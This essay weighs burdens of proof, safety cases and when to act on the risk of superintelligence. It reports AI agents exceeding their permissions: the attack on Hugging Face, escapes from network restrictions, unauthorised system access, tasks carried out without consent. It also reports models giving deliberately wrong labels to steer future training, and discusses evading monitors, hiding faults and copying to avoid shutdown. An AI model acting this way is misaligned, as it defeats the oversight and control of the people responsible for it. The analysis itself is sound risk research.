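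The saying follows from probability theory as a rule about belief. Evidence that is ten times likelier if a claim is true than if it is false multiplies the odds of the claim by ten. Suppose a reader starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. To reach 50 percent, the reader needs evidence that is about 1,000 times likelier if the claim is true. Reaching 95 percent, one of the thresholds for the leaky worldwide ban, takes a factor of about 19,000. Reaching the 2 percent that would justify cheap safety rules takes a factor of only about 20. So Yudkowsky and Soares need extraordinary evidence for the claim in their title, but a legislator can support milder measures on much weaker evidence.

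The saying also leaves open which claim is extraordinary. A reader who compares superintelligence to a more intelligent species rather than to past technologies may find it more surprising that people would stay in charge.

Reason's best argument is that the book makes every intelligent system an agent by definition, because it describes intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Reason points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them. That is a fair criticism of the book's wording. But the review also claims that language models cannot act in the world, and that the parts of an AI agent that plan and carry out tasks rely on traditional, interpretable techniques. These claims no longer hold, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long tasks themselves. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes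 the Wall Street Journal on one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026. In tests it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their rule on political legitimacy, which is a stronger justification. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials owe citizens an especially good explanation when a policy burdens people heavily and unevenly. Political philosophers call this requirement public justification. A forecaster's estimate of a 10 percent risk of extinction does poorly by this standard, because the reasons for choosing 10 percent rather than 1 percent depend largely on the forecaster's intuition.

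But not every argument for restricting AI depends on such a number. Any citizen can check that some companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and that their engineers can't tell from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation. Those are public reasons, though they may support licensing better than a ban. Governments also often regulate when the facts are disputed, and would do very little if they had to wait for every reasonable person to agree.

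Public justification applies to permission as well. If a government allows a company to risk everyone's life, citizens who think the risk is too high are still exposed to it, and they too can ask for reasons they could accept.

### A burden on those who build

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) develops this complaint with a story about a taxi. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. In Altman's case, nobody knows the probability of disaster. More is also at stake on both sides, since the model might do a great deal of good but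 could kill eight billion people. And unlike the driver, Altman does not ask the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver.

The second difference is the weakest of the three. The taxi story offers a gain of only five minutes, whereas Bostrom's models offer cures and extra years of life, for which many people would accept a 1 percent risk of death. The story is better at showing that the person making the decision shouldn't be the only one to judge whether the gain is worth the risk.

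Informed consent in medicine means that a doctor may not operate on patients who have not agreed to the risk. Häggström admits that this cannot work for a technology that affects everyone. No large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto, but without one people cannot opt out. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know the subject well. That would be more legitimate than a decision by a few executives, but it would leave out most of the people at risk, since Kenyans and Brazilians cannot vote in an American election. A ban would also need collective consent, because it would deprive sick people of possible cures without their agreement.

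OpenAI now accepts part of this position. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a company post on fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI would develop better AI without human direction. OpenAI wrote that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), it also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today, so its promise of a democratic choice doesn't cover the models it is training now.

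Consent does not settle how much risk developers may impose. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström doesn't give his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He says developers should have to demonstrate convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. He also warns against applying the figure to each product separately. If every new model carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases (0.98^35 is 0.49). To keep the total risk at 2 percent, each release could carry only about 0.06 percent.

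A person can put this burden on developers without finding the book convincing. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares fail to justify their thesis, and he says it is unclear whether humanity will survive. He would still demand an extremely low probability of extinction from AI developers, and he doesn't think they are on course to be justifiably confident that powerful AI is safe. His position needs much weaker premises than the book's because he only has to show that the arguments for safety have gaps.

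The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, turns this burden of proof into a policy proposal. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

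The first condition is close to the "no buts" standard with the sides reversed. Opponents of a ban say it must wait until informed people stop objecting to the case for danger, while the signatories say superintelligence must wait until most of them stop objecting to the case for safety. Scientists might also struggle to agree about a machine that nobody may build. If Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest once a finished system is available for testing, the prohibition would delay the evidence needed to lift it. The signatories could answer that research on weaker systems would remain legal, and that if this research could never show whether a stronger system was safe, that would be a reason not to build one. The second condition adds a separate requirement, because the public could refuse even a machine that every scientist considered safe.

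### The same evidence under each rule

The table applies these rules to two legislators. One puts the risk at 2.1 percent after weighting the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned experts, and the other accepts the median AI researcher's estimate of 10 percent.

| Who has to prove what | At a risk of 2.1% | At a risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm-raisers: disaster, with no live objection left | Fail | Fail |
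| Alarm-raisers: disaster more likely than not | Fail | Fail |
| Developers: safety beyond reasonable doubt (91%) | Succeed, at 97.9% | Fail narrowly, at 90% |
| Developers: a risk no higher than Aaronson's 2% | Fail narrowly | Fail |
| Developers: scientific consensus and public support | Fail | Fail |

The side with the burden of proof loses in nine of the ten cases. The one success is hardly reassuring, since few people would board an aircraft with a 97.9 percent chance of arriving safely. When neither side can prove much, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden, so a debater who insists on a particular rule for assigning it may be assuming the conclusion.

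We can also hold the sceptics to their own standard. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three arguments that critics often make in the press, rewrote them as numbered premises and checked each one.

The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, for instance by increasing investment in AI and letting technology executives dominate policy. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Even if the warnings did have bad effects, that would have no bearing on whether they are true.

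Another argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness or malice, so working on those is enough. Swoboda and colleagues point out that researchers who each behave sensibly might together produce something dangerous. If defenders of the argument call that carelessness too, every technological accident counts as a human failing, and no one can use the argument to decide what to do.

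The last objection is that humanity will pass several checkpoints where it can stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would expect this and copy itself first. They think stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. Pinker's advice is also an odd objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they want governments to stop anyone from building such a computer.

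The three arguments for safety are weak, and none meets a "no buts" standard, but refuting them does not prove that the danger is real. Some of the replies also fall short of that standard. The claim that a superintelligence would evade a shutdown follows largely from how the paper defines "superintelligence". Reason's own argument that markets and societies would hold a superintelligence in check is a thought experiment of the sort it criticises in the book. Swoboda and colleagues chose popular arguments, which are not necessarily the best ones, and one of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this danger.

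A legislator who has a usable probability needs no separate burden of proof, because they can compare that probability with the action threshold, which already weighs both kinds of mistake. The burden is more useful for deciding who must produce evidence. Developers have the models, the test results and the money, and they chose to create the risk, so they can reasonably be asked to show that a system is safe. A government that wants to bomb a data centre is also choosing to do something dangerous, and should have to justify the bombing separately. A company's failure to prove its system safe may justify refusing it a licence without justifying a war.

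### Safety cases

Other industries already have a way for developers to carry this burden, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers divide a main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. For an AI system, the main claim might be that a training run will not cause a catastrophe. Two supporting claims might be that the model cannot get out of its sandbox, the sealed computer environment in which it runs, and that monitors would catch it if it tried. Engineers would support the first with records of failed attempts to break out, and the second with tests of how many planted violations the monitors detect. Reviewers then look for missing steps in the argument and tests that don't support their claims.

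A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It doesn't have to remove every doubt, but somebody must decide what risk is acceptable. The argument may fail if the context changes because the system gains new abilities or its users give it new tools.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety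 and the chief scientist, would review each case, and that any of them could veto the run. It adds that the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and that the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alarm in time.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. The company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and on cutting the models off from the internet. It has also learned not to depend on sandboxing alone, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. An argument from containment is reasonable for a model that people can contain, but it gives little reason to think a superintelligence would be safe, since it might find a way out that no test had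 revealed.

Häggström doubts that testing can prove a model safe. Engineers can try only a finite number of situations, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may hide what it can do. Developers can trust the results only if the model lacks the ability or the inclination to deceive them, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish. If he is right, requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban until somebody invents better methods. Requiring proof that superintelligence kills everyone also sets an impossible standard, and amounts to permanent permission to build it, because no survivable experiment could provide that proof.

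OpenAI's veto also belongs to people whose employer profits from the run. In most industries that use safety cases, an outside regulator can reject them. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's decisions, but it is part of the same organisation. Mowshowitz thinks the proposal might not be enough, but that it would be "miles ahead" of present practice if the company fully carried it out.

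### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

The Manhattan Project physicists faced this burden. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, soon concluded that this would not happen.

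Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fullest analysis in the report LA-602. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose, mainly as radiation. The reaction could spread only if it released more energy than the air lost, and they found the losses were always greater. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But in their last sentence, which Häggström quotes, they called for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

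Häggström writes that the Trinity test of July 1945 went ahead despite that warning. But the report containing the warning dates from 1946, so nobody in charge of the test could have read it beforehand. A weaker version of his point still holds, because the measurements still missing in 1946 were also missing in 1945. The physicists had a well-tested theory and a calculation that colleagues could check, but they could still have overlooked something, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb later did.

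Writers often say that Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, set a limit of three in a million on the chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from an interview with him that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, about 17 years after the discussions it describes. LA-602 contains no such probability, and Bethe later denied that there had ever been any chance of igniting the atmosphere. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gave no number and recalled insisting on a firm and reliable conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea, a standard that would have ruled out accepting even a small chance. The three in a million figure is therefore weak evidence of what anyone decided in 1942, but it is still a useful comparison. With about 2.3 billion people alive, it would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10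 percent is about 33,000 times as high.

Häggström sees a similar pattern in the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, said that further research was needed, and released it. OpenAI had tests of one model but no theory comparable to the physicists' that could show what the tests had missed. In both cases the people who built the technology also decided whether they had proved enough. The physicists at least had the excuse that their wartime project was secret, so they could not have asked for the public's consent.

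### Private violence

In April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail. According to the blog essay *On AI Doom*, it got no further than a driveway gate, and the suspect had written that AI companies were driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. Even a very strong case for a ban would not justify such an attack. A government has to give public reasons for a ban, courts can review it, and a later government can repeal it. A lone attacker answers to nobody and may be acting on a mistake that any of those checks would have caught. If 10,000 people believe the danger is extreme, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly deciding that violence is justified, the chance that at least one of them will is 63 percent. Violence would not remove the danger either, as Yudkowsky argued with his example of the puppies. He and Soares tell readers in a footnote to their book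 that violence would be ineffective "even if you feel desperate". Reason mentions the footnote while warning that the book's rhetoric risks inviting terrorism.

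## Acting now or waiting for evidence

A burden of proof determines which side loses on the evidence available today, but a legislator can also postpone the decision and hope for better evidence. Waiting avoids spending resources to prevent a danger that turns out to be imaginary, but a real danger might strike in the meantime.

### The waiting calculation

Suppose a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real. If it is real and nobody acts, it will cause a disaster that does 100 units of harm. An action that does 5 units of harm would prevent it completely. Never acting has an expected harm of 20 units, compared with 5 for acting now, so acting now is much better.

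Now suppose that perfect evidence will arrive in a year. Someone who waits for it will pay for the action only if the danger is real, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 5, or 1. Economists call the 4 points saved option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. But the disaster might happen during the year. If q is the chance of that, waiting costs

100q + 5(0.2 − q) = 1 + 95q

This is less than 5 as long as q is below about 4.2 percent. Since the danger has a 20 percent chance of existing, that condition holds if a real danger would have less than about a 21 percent chance of striking within the year.

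Evidence is rarely perfect, so suppose the test gives no false alarms but misses half of all real dangers. There is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real and the test finds it, which adds 0.5 to the expected loss, and a 10 percent chance that the danger is real and the test misses it, which adds 10. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of at least 10.5, even if the disaster cannot happen during the year. This is more than twice the expected loss from acting now.

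That figure assumes that people won't act after a clean result, but they should. The danger would still have an 11 percent chance of being real (0.1 ÷ 0.9), and the action is worth taking at anything above 5 percent. Evidence has option value only if some result would change what people do. Here they should act whatever the test finds, so they have no reason to wait for it.

Waiting for evidence fails to stop a real danger if the danger strikes before the evidence arrives or if the test misses it. For an action that costs 5, waiting is better than acting now only if fewer than 21 percent of real dangers would be missed in one of these ways. This limit depends heavily on the cost of the action.

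| Cost of the action | Waiting is better if fewer than this share of real dangers get through | Highest tolerable chance of disaster during the year, with perfect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 21% | 4.2% |
| 15 | 71% | 14% |

So a legislator might vote for incident reporting today and, on the same evidence, reasonably want another year of research before voting for a ban.

The calculation also assumes that the action would work just as well a year later. A ban on superintelligence might not, because more companies would have the chips and know the methods needed to build it. If the action costs 5 and the delay makes it a fifth less effective, waiting has no advantage over acting now, even with perfect evidence and no chance of disaster during the year.

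### What people can undo

Option value usually favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building, so uncertainty is a reason to delay building. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to make any further choices.

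Some bans also have effects that are hard to reverse. A worldwide inspection agency might outlast its purpose, and ending a ban cannot bring back people who died while it delayed a cure. A moratorium that expires after a year unless legislators renew it keeps more options open.

Yudkowsky's view, as Piper describes it in The Argument, is that if a plane has a 50 percent chance of crashing, you ground it first and let the engineers run their tests afterwards. In the example above, suppose a one-year pause costs 1 and rules out disaster while the evidence comes in. The expected cost is then 2, with 1 for the pause and 1 for the chance of having to act at the end. That is better than acting permanently now, and better than waiting without a pause if the chance of disaster during the year is above about 1 percent.

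The comparison depends on engineers being able to test a plane on the ground, but nobody can test a superintelligence before it is built. If a pause in AI development produced no new evidence, the legislator would have lost 1 and would still face the original choice. The case for a pause is therefore stronger if researchers can learn a lot from existing systems.

### Fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman too quickly for people to correct their mistakes. The usual reason for expecting one is that an AI better than people at AI research could improve itself, and the improved version could do the same again, faster. Anyone who waited for evidence would then act too late against nearly every real danger, because the disaster would come before the evidence or at the same time.

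Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk, argues that the book's drastic proposals depend on a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares's very low limit on chips makes sense if the danger is a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter, and that can improve its own code until it hardly matters how many chips it has. Their claim that humanity gets only one try at alignment assumes that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything. She thinks we will get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is quick. Yet the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but that it has spent plenty of time in between.

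Collier reports that Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her review by saying his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. She doesn't give his reasons, but Barnett and colleagues quote an argument from the book's online supplement that would support him. The argument is that if you tried to enslave a brood of young dragons, it would make little difference whether they grew up quickly or slowly, because once grown they would look at each other, nod, and "roast you".

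Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They expect AIs to spend a long time at intermediate levels of power. Microsoft has that much power now, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world. AIs at that level would make mistakes that people could survive and correct. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, developers made language models far more controllable by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing what they found.

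Slow progress in AI gives people time, but the time helps only if faults appear early. Suppose AI passes through ten levels of ability, a serious fault is equally likely to appear first at any level, and such a fault is fatal only at the tenth. People would then discover nine in ten faults while they could still fix them. If AI jumped from the first level to the tenth, they would discover only one in ten in time. If an AI hid its faults until it was strong enough to overpower people, they would discover none in time, however slowly it progressed.

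Yudkowsky therefore does not need fast takeoff, but without it he must assume that dangerous faults stay hidden or that fixes for weak systems fail on strong ones. Collier is right that the book needs some premise of this kind to justify its certainty. If progress were gradual and no such premise held, the risk would still be serious, but the outcome would no longer be an "easy call".

Piper says the weakest part of the book's argument is the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight. She grants that if this idea is true, we can't safely wait for proof. She also doubts that the world will give up the wealth AI could bring unless there is proof that superintelligence is possible, close and impossible to control.

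Even a weak premise can greatly affect when to act. Suppose a reader thinks that 30 percent of real dangers would arrive by fast takeoff, too late for any evidence to help. That is above the 21 percent limit for an action that costs 5, so the reader should take that action now. But it is well below the 71 percent limit for a ban that costs 15, so the reader could still wait before supporting the ban.

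### Whether evidence can arrive in time

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether science could settle the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis is too dangerous to test directly, and even indirect experiments usually require someone to build powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. They therefore ask what a mathematical model would have to include before we could learn anything from it.

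They illustrate the problem with Alice's rocket, which Bob thinks will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test his argument. Likewise, a model of extinction by AI must include the features that the argument relies on. The AI must be able to take apart almost anything around it. The model can't treat "human" or "harm" as already defined, because the difficulty of defining such concepts is part of the argument. Extinction must be a possible outcome, and the AI needs some way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or persuading people to help.

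Each requirement makes the model more complicated, but a rigorous result also requires that experts be able to work out the AI's best strategy. They can do this for simple games, but those leave out much of what makes the argument worrying. The real world meets all the other requirements, but experts can't work out the AI's best strategy there. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be invisible to current scientific methods.

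This makes it unwise to promise to act "once science has confirmed the danger", since confirmation might never come even if the danger is real. But the paper is about establishing the whole hypothesis, and it acknowledges that researchers might learn something by splitting the question into parts. The hypothesis also concerns goals pursued without limit, and perhaps no real machine can pursue a goal that way.

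In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) gives three further reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes, why good arguments are hard to find. The most convincing argument for the danger would be a detailed route to extinction, but working one out would help to create the danger. People would act on a sufficiently convincing warning, so the predicted disaster would probably not happen. And if people can describe a route in detail, it doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so we learn little from it about what a superintelligence might do.

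Nielsen, who thinks the risk is significant, says the paradoxes obstruct good arguments against it as much as those for it. He suspects this is why people so often fall back on intuition and their friends' opinions. But the paradoxes don't affect every kind of evidence. For instance, an experiment in which a model disobeys its developers doesn't reveal how to destroy the world.

Such experiments could miss a different danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental problem is the power superintelligence would give people, which would make terrible technologies easier to create even if no AI ever went rogue. A government that waited for rogue behaviour before acting would have no warning of this danger.

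Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the harsher accusation that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. They want the theory to also make predictions about weaker systems, which could be tested without a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of its goals, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Nobody would believe in such a plot without more specific evidence, even though the cookies are consistent with it.

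One commenter replied that logical arguments about future systems are legitimate, and that the worrying behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. When researchers produce that behaviour earlier, critics call the experiment artificial. Another commenter thought the dispute over whether AIs have alien goals was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish goals would be dangerous too.

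Suppose we would have a 90 percent chance of seeing models scheme if the book's theory were true, and a 30 percent chance if it were false. Seeing scheming would then triple the odds that the theory is true, while not seeing it would divide them by seven. The book's supplement lists cases of blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models, and says they look just like what the theory predicts. If that is right, good behaviour in the same tests would have counted against the theory, and its defenders can't dismiss such results in future. Barnett and colleagues cite the fact that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, but by the time anyone caught a capable AI doing that, it could be too late to act.

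### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence bears mainly on two of the book's intermediate premises, that developers can't reliably control what they train and that AIs come to pursue goals of their own. The best-known incident is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A reader of the *Book Review* in Changing Lanes called it a clear case of AIs wanting something, namely to pass a test. The attack is good evidence that agents will pursue a goal by means their developers never intended, but weaker evidence that they have goals of their own, because OpenAI set them the test.

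Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August while preparing transcripts for METR. This matters to anyone who plans to wait for warning signs, because a company that was looking for such incidents still overlooked one for months.

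The grading experiment that impressed the reviewer in Changing Lanes is better evidence about goals. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave models 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with political surveillance. The models had to say whether the AI had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers told the models that developers would use a "no" to train future models out of such refusals.

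The reviewer quoted two error rates as if they applied to all models, 74 percent under that threat and 3 percent when a "yes" carried the punishment instead, but both came from Claude Opus 4.8. Under the first threat, other Claude models were wrong 62 to 86 percent of the time, while models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot were wrong 1 to 14 percent of the time. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results, because they chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. A stricter definition of following instructions greatly reduced the errors. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 17 percent of the time when it could decline to answer. These were simulations, and models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

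The reviewer called the result a gesture towards a goal and said he was changing his mind because of it. The models were trying, without being asked, to influence how developers would train future models. But they were protecting an AI's willingness to refuse to help with surveillance or to cause distress, a value many people would share. The experiment supports the premise that capable AIs pursue ends of their own, but it also fits Barnett and colleagues' view that those ends are recognisably human.

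We can't tell from this evidence whether an AI's goals would remain compatible with human survival as it became much stronger, or whether it could defeat humanity. But the incidents show that some warning shots come early enough for people to survive them. That makes waiting more reasonable, as long as people respond to the warnings.

### How developers and governments responded

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped again in September, when another agent got past its network restrictions, and restarted on 1 October, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*. By then Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an agreement among the companies on the pace of development, and international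 cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. At the end of September the leading American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included a promise to establish safety standards.

The companies soon released stronger models. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but on 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. A week later, employees of both companies told the news site Axios that some unreleased models were better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything on the market, but harder to control. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays the story, says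 people at the companies were discussing whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk. Neither company had announced a general halt.

By early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play. Amodei had proposed legislation a few hours earlier. OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic had delayed the first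 stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any incident.

This record is evidence against the premise that nothing that happens before superintelligence will change the outcome. The incidents led OpenAI to stop training and withhold a product, and may have helped persuade its leaders to ask for limits on their own industry. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough to resume. Someone who expected companies to ignore every warning should now be somewhat more hopeful, but not confident that companies would stop for as long as a serious problem required.

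### Commitments with a trigger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI changes faster than evidence about its risks emerges. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell discuss the second mistake in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. They value evidence highly, but argue that governments that want evidence-based policy must first ensure that someone produces the evidence. They recommend measures such as independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection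 for whistleblowers.

The waiting calculation supports them. When the test misses half of real dangers, the best choice is to act at once, at a cost of 5. Waiting would cost 2.9 if the test missed only a tenth of real dangers and there were no chance of disaster during the year. Improving the test this much would therefore be worth up to 2.1, about two fifths of the cost of acting.

Governments can also decide in advance which evidence will lead to which measure, as the space agencies did for asteroids. Piper describes a moderate faction in AI safety that wants to keep studying AI as it becomes more powerful, and promises to support regulation if it turns out that AI really is going to kill us all. This is a loose version of the same idea, and people can put off acting on it indefinitely because every new incident leaves some room for doubt. A firmer commitment would name the measurement,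 the person or agency that makes it, and the action that follows.

A suitable measurement for a trigger is hard to find. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that scores depend on each company's data and methods. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so it is hard to say what score is dangerous.

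OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. The ability to monitor is a better trigger than perplexity because waiting makes sense only while people can still collect evidence. If monitoring begins to fail, more real dangers will go undetected, which is a reason to stop waiting even if nobody has yet seen a model cause serious harm.

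The trigger also has to come early enough. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and AI could become unstoppable within a year of the first clear warning, governments would have to do most of the work before that warning. They could count chips, train inspectors and agree on a draft while the evidence was still weak. These steps require little sacrifice and shouldn't wait. Even this plan would fail if takeoff were fast enough, so the more likely a reader thinks such a takeoff is, the weaker the evidence they should accept as a trigger.

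### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of swine flu. More than 200 others at the base had caught the virus, which experts thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country before the next winter. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March.

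Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg investigated the decision for the next administration and published their account as *The Swine Flu Affair*. They found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at about 2 to 20 percent. Top officials did not hear these estimates. The health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

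Russell Alexander, a member of the committee that advised Sencer, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus appeared elsewhere. Supporters of immediate vaccination answered that flu might cross the country faster than health workers could give the injections. That was a reasonable argument for a disease that air passengers could carry anywhere in a day. The possibility of a fast takeoff supports the same argument against waiting.

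The southern hemisphere's winter then passed without a swine flu epidemic, and nobody found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. The government began vaccinating people on 1 October anyway. It suspended the programme on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by then. No pandemic occurred, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

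Preparing for a pandemic was still sensible. Even a 2 percent chance of one that killed a million people would have meant 20,000 expected deaths, far more than the vaccine caused. But in March the government decided both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, although it could have waited until after the southern winter to decide whether to use it. Alexander had asked his colleagues what new evidence would make them choose mass vaccination over a stockpile, but the committee never settled on an answer.
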